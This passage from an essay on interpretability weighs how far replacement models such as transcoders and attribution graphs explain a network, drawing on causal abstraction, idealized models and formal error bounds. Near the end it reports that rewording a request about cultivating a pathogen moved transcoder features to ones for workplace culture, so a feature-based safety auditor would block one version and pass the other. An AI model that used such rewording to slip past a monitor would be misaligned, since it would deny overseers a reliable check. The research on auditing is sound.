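Another response is to test the translation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear translation on some names and tested it on others, it failed. This is good evidence that it had memorized facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the network uses.

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result. On their view, the early-answer circuit does implement the two-step algorithm, but the algorithm may explain it poorly. They judge explanations by how well they predict behaviour in new situations. If a child compares shapes and facial expressions by the two-step method, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A translation that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

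This answer is reasonable, but it turns the dispute about replacements into one about what makes an explanation good. Restricting the interventions in advance is more useful to researchers who want to know which steps a network takes. Transcoders already do this to some extent, because training fixes their decoder vectors before any intervention test. Passing the test is much less informative for a translation that was trained to pass it. The triviality result is therefore only a weak objection to intervention tests with fixed transcoder features, though it is a strong objection to accepting any translation that works.

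### Replacements as sources of hypotheses

Anthropic's stated practice is to treat attribution graphs as hypotheses to test in the original network, which avoids much of the dispute. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also describes the models that interpretability researchers propose as hypotheses about what the network computes, and adds that the realistic aim for large networks is an approximate causal abstraction. On this view, the explanation comes from the interventions that confirm the graph, so the graph doesn't have to explain anything by itself.

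This is the safest position, but the quality of the replacement still matters after testing. Suppose an intervention test confirms 80% of the real edges in a graph and 5% of the false ones. If 80% of the edges a replacement suggests are real, 98.5% of the confirmed edges are real. If only 20% are real, the figure falls to 80%. Researchers also confirm only a small part of most graphs, so many of the edges readers see remain hypotheses.

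A replacement trained to match only the original network's outputs would be a poor source of hypotheses about how that network computes, since nothing in the training favours the steps the network uses. The merged feature would be a good source because it suggests a clear test, changing both layers' outputs together.

The skipped step is the hardest case for this position. The replacement's hypothesis has passed every test, so researchers might reasonably accept it for now. But if Texas is missing from the graph, they have no reason to try changing it. They would have to get that idea from another source, such as a per-layer transcoder, a probe, or their own knowledge of geography. Researchers who test only the hypotheses they draw from one replacement can remove its false edges without ever finding the steps it leaves out.

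### Replacements as idealized models

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, and it works well for air in a tyre but badly for a gas about to condense. A replacement model might explain a network in the same way, as long as its errors don't matter for the question at hand.

Bushnaq and colleagues similarly call descriptions mostly faithful when they leave out nearly inactive circuits. Geiger and colleagues make a related point about mistakes. Suppose a network follows the two-step equality algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as equal. A model that included this exception would be more accurate, but the simple algorithm may explain more, because it lets us say that the network made an error.

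An idealization is safe only if its users know where it fails. Chemists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but researchers know much less about when transcoders do. Ladner and Althoff tested one limit by rewording sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, the index averaged 0.57 after they replaced one word with a synonym and 0.31 after a language model rephrased the sentence. These values correspond to keeping roughly 14 and 9 of the 20 features.

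In one example, a small rewording of a request about cultivating a pathogen changed its features to ones for workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have blocked one version and allowed the other.

Some of this instability comes from the networks themselves. In a test on GPT-2, the network's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions, so a faithful replacement should have changed some of its features too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how far a replacement can drift from the original across a whole set of similar inputs. A transcoder passes at tolerance $\delta$ if, for every activation $h$ in the set,

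$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta,$$

which means that no single coordinate of the output is wrong by more than $\delta$. They used formal verification to prove such limits instead of sampling a few inputs. In GPT-2 the errors grew in later layers. Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90% at one layer.

The idealized view needs a proven limit on error to answer questions about activations. An auditor could then know how far a rewording could make the replacement diverge from the network. Such a limit doesn't settle questions about steps, as the error-free CLT for the Boolean network showed.

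So whether the errors matter depends on what the replacement is used for. Repeated addition is good enough for predicting products but not for finding intermediate results. The merged feature is harmless unless someone wants to edit one layer alone. The replacement that skips Texas is adequate for predicting what happens when the city in the prompt changes, but not for correcting the state the network assigns to Dallas, because it lacks the step that would need editing.
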